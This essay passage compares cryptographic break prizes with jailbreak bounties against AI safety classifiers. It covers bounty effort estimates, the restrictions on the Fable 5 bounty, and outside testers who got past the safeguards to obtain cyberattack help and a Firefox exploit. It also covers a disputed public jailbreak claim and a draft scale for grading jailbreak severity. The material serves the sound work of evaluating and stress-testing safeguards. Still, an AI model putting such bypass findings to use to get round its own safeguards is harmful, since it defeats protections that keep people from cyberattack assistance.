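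People attacked the final version of Anthropic's classifiers for about 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The formula implies that finding one would take at least 580 hours of similar work, or about $58,000 at $100 an hour. More entrants or hours without a success would raise this minimum but could never show that no attack exists.

If a prize goes unclaimed, probably nobody knows of an attack that they value at less than the prize. An intelligence agency or a criminal group might know of one, value it much more highly and keep quiet. There may also be an attack that nobody has found yet. The $50,000 SIKE prize went unclaimed until somebody thought of the right theorem.

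Both minimums apply to finding the attack, not to using it. Cryptographers took 11 years to find the attack on SIKE, but once Castryck and Decru published their program, anyone could use it to break a key in an hour.

The assumption of similar work is the weakest part of the calculation. In 569,000 attempts, bounty entrants found no jailbreak that got the third set-up in the table to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

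### An empty contest and a restricted one

If a builder offers $1 million for breaking a filter and nobody enters the contest, the builder can truthfully announce that the prize went unclaimed. But since nobody attacked the filter, the contest provides no evidence of how hard it is to break. The size of a prize is useful as evidence only if it led somebody to try.

A contest full of beginners is nearly as uninformative, though organisers can check entrants' skill by including a target they know is breakable. The number of people invited is also a poor measure of effort, since more than half of those Anthropic invited to its first bounty were never active.

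Now suppose the contest has plenty of skilled entrants but allows only messages typed by hand. An automated program could find an attack in 20 hours. The entrants work for 3,000 hours and find nothing, so the formula gives a minimum of 1,000 hours. That is a fair estimate for hand-typed attacks but 50 times too high for a real attacker, who can use an automated program.

The Fable 5 bounty had some of this problem. In the public part, people made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours to get help with cyberattacks. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. But according to Anthropic's system card, participants could not connect their own programs directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after the filter blocked it. They were also attacking an older model with similar safeguards, not Fable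 5.

Testers with fewer restrictions got further. The UK's AI Security Institute, using manual and automated methods on the final safeguards, got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After about two more days, its jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack but could not reliably complete one. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent five days on an earlier version of the safeguards and got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. These testers may have done better because they were more skilled as well as less restricted. The institute warned that the time it took did not measure the safeguards' strength, since it was adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

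In July, FAR.AI's leaderboard also recorded no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so the safeguards seem strong. Anthropic's stated aim was modest. It wanted them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it promised to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak.

### Objections to open attack

Publishing a design, or a successful attack on it, can help people who want to do harm, but the usual reply is that defenders gain more. Anthropic takes this view of software flaws, because a public report tells every owner what to fix. That argument is strongest before anyone depends on the design. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June 2026 and published it in July, and no product had to change. Companies can also limit the risk by using a new method alongside an old one. Google and Cloudflare combined SIKE with a conventional method when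 they tried it on real web traffic in 2019, so its later failure did not by itself expose those connections.

The reply is weaker for cryptography that is already in use and could take years to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the methods behind the weaknesses they announced in December. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) repeats a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both sides could be partly right, because researchers can look for flaws without publishing every method at once, as long as someone independent can confirm that the flaws are real.

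Builders of AI filters can also compromise on openness. Sharma and colleagues explained the structure of their system to the participants but left some details out of the paper. This partly departs from Kerckhoffs's principle and makes their claim harder for outsiders to check.

Another objection is that attackers choose what they find interesting or well paid, and leave dull but important systems alone. Schneier warned that unless a cipher ends up in a high-profile product, nobody may ever look at it closely again. Anthropic says that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve. Owners can respond by paying attackers for their time, as Anthropic did when its private contest stalled, or for partial results.

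AI models may help more, because they can work through unglamorous targets cheaply. They have produced a practical attack, running in under an hour, on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. But Claude's early runs on AES ended with messages that nothing easy remained to be found, and the researcher had to insist on harder ideas. People also have to check the results. The improved attack on seven-round AES took a week to find, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

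The hardest objection to answer is that cryptographers agree on what counts as a break and most other fields don't. A cipher's designers state how many steps an attack should take, and any attack that takes fewer counts as a break. Jailbreaks have no such standard. Soon after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator said he had got past its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

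A second dispute had larger consequences. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. When the US government learned of this, it placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, because weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

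Anthropic has since drafted a scale that grades jailbreaks from 0 to 4. It considers how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A serious jailbreak can become trivial on this scale within a few years, once ordinary tools can do as much. The scale makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would make a poor contest rule because entrants couldn't tell in advance whether an attack would count.

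A contest doesn't need the whole field to agree, though. Its organisers can set one narrow goal, such as extracting a secret string or getting answers to eight fixed questions, and get a clear result for that goal. They should also let somebody other than the builder decide whether an attack succeeded. Anthropic built Fable 5's safeguards and was the main judge of whether Pliny had broken them, whereas Deutsche Telekom had no say in whether the attack on Magenta worked.
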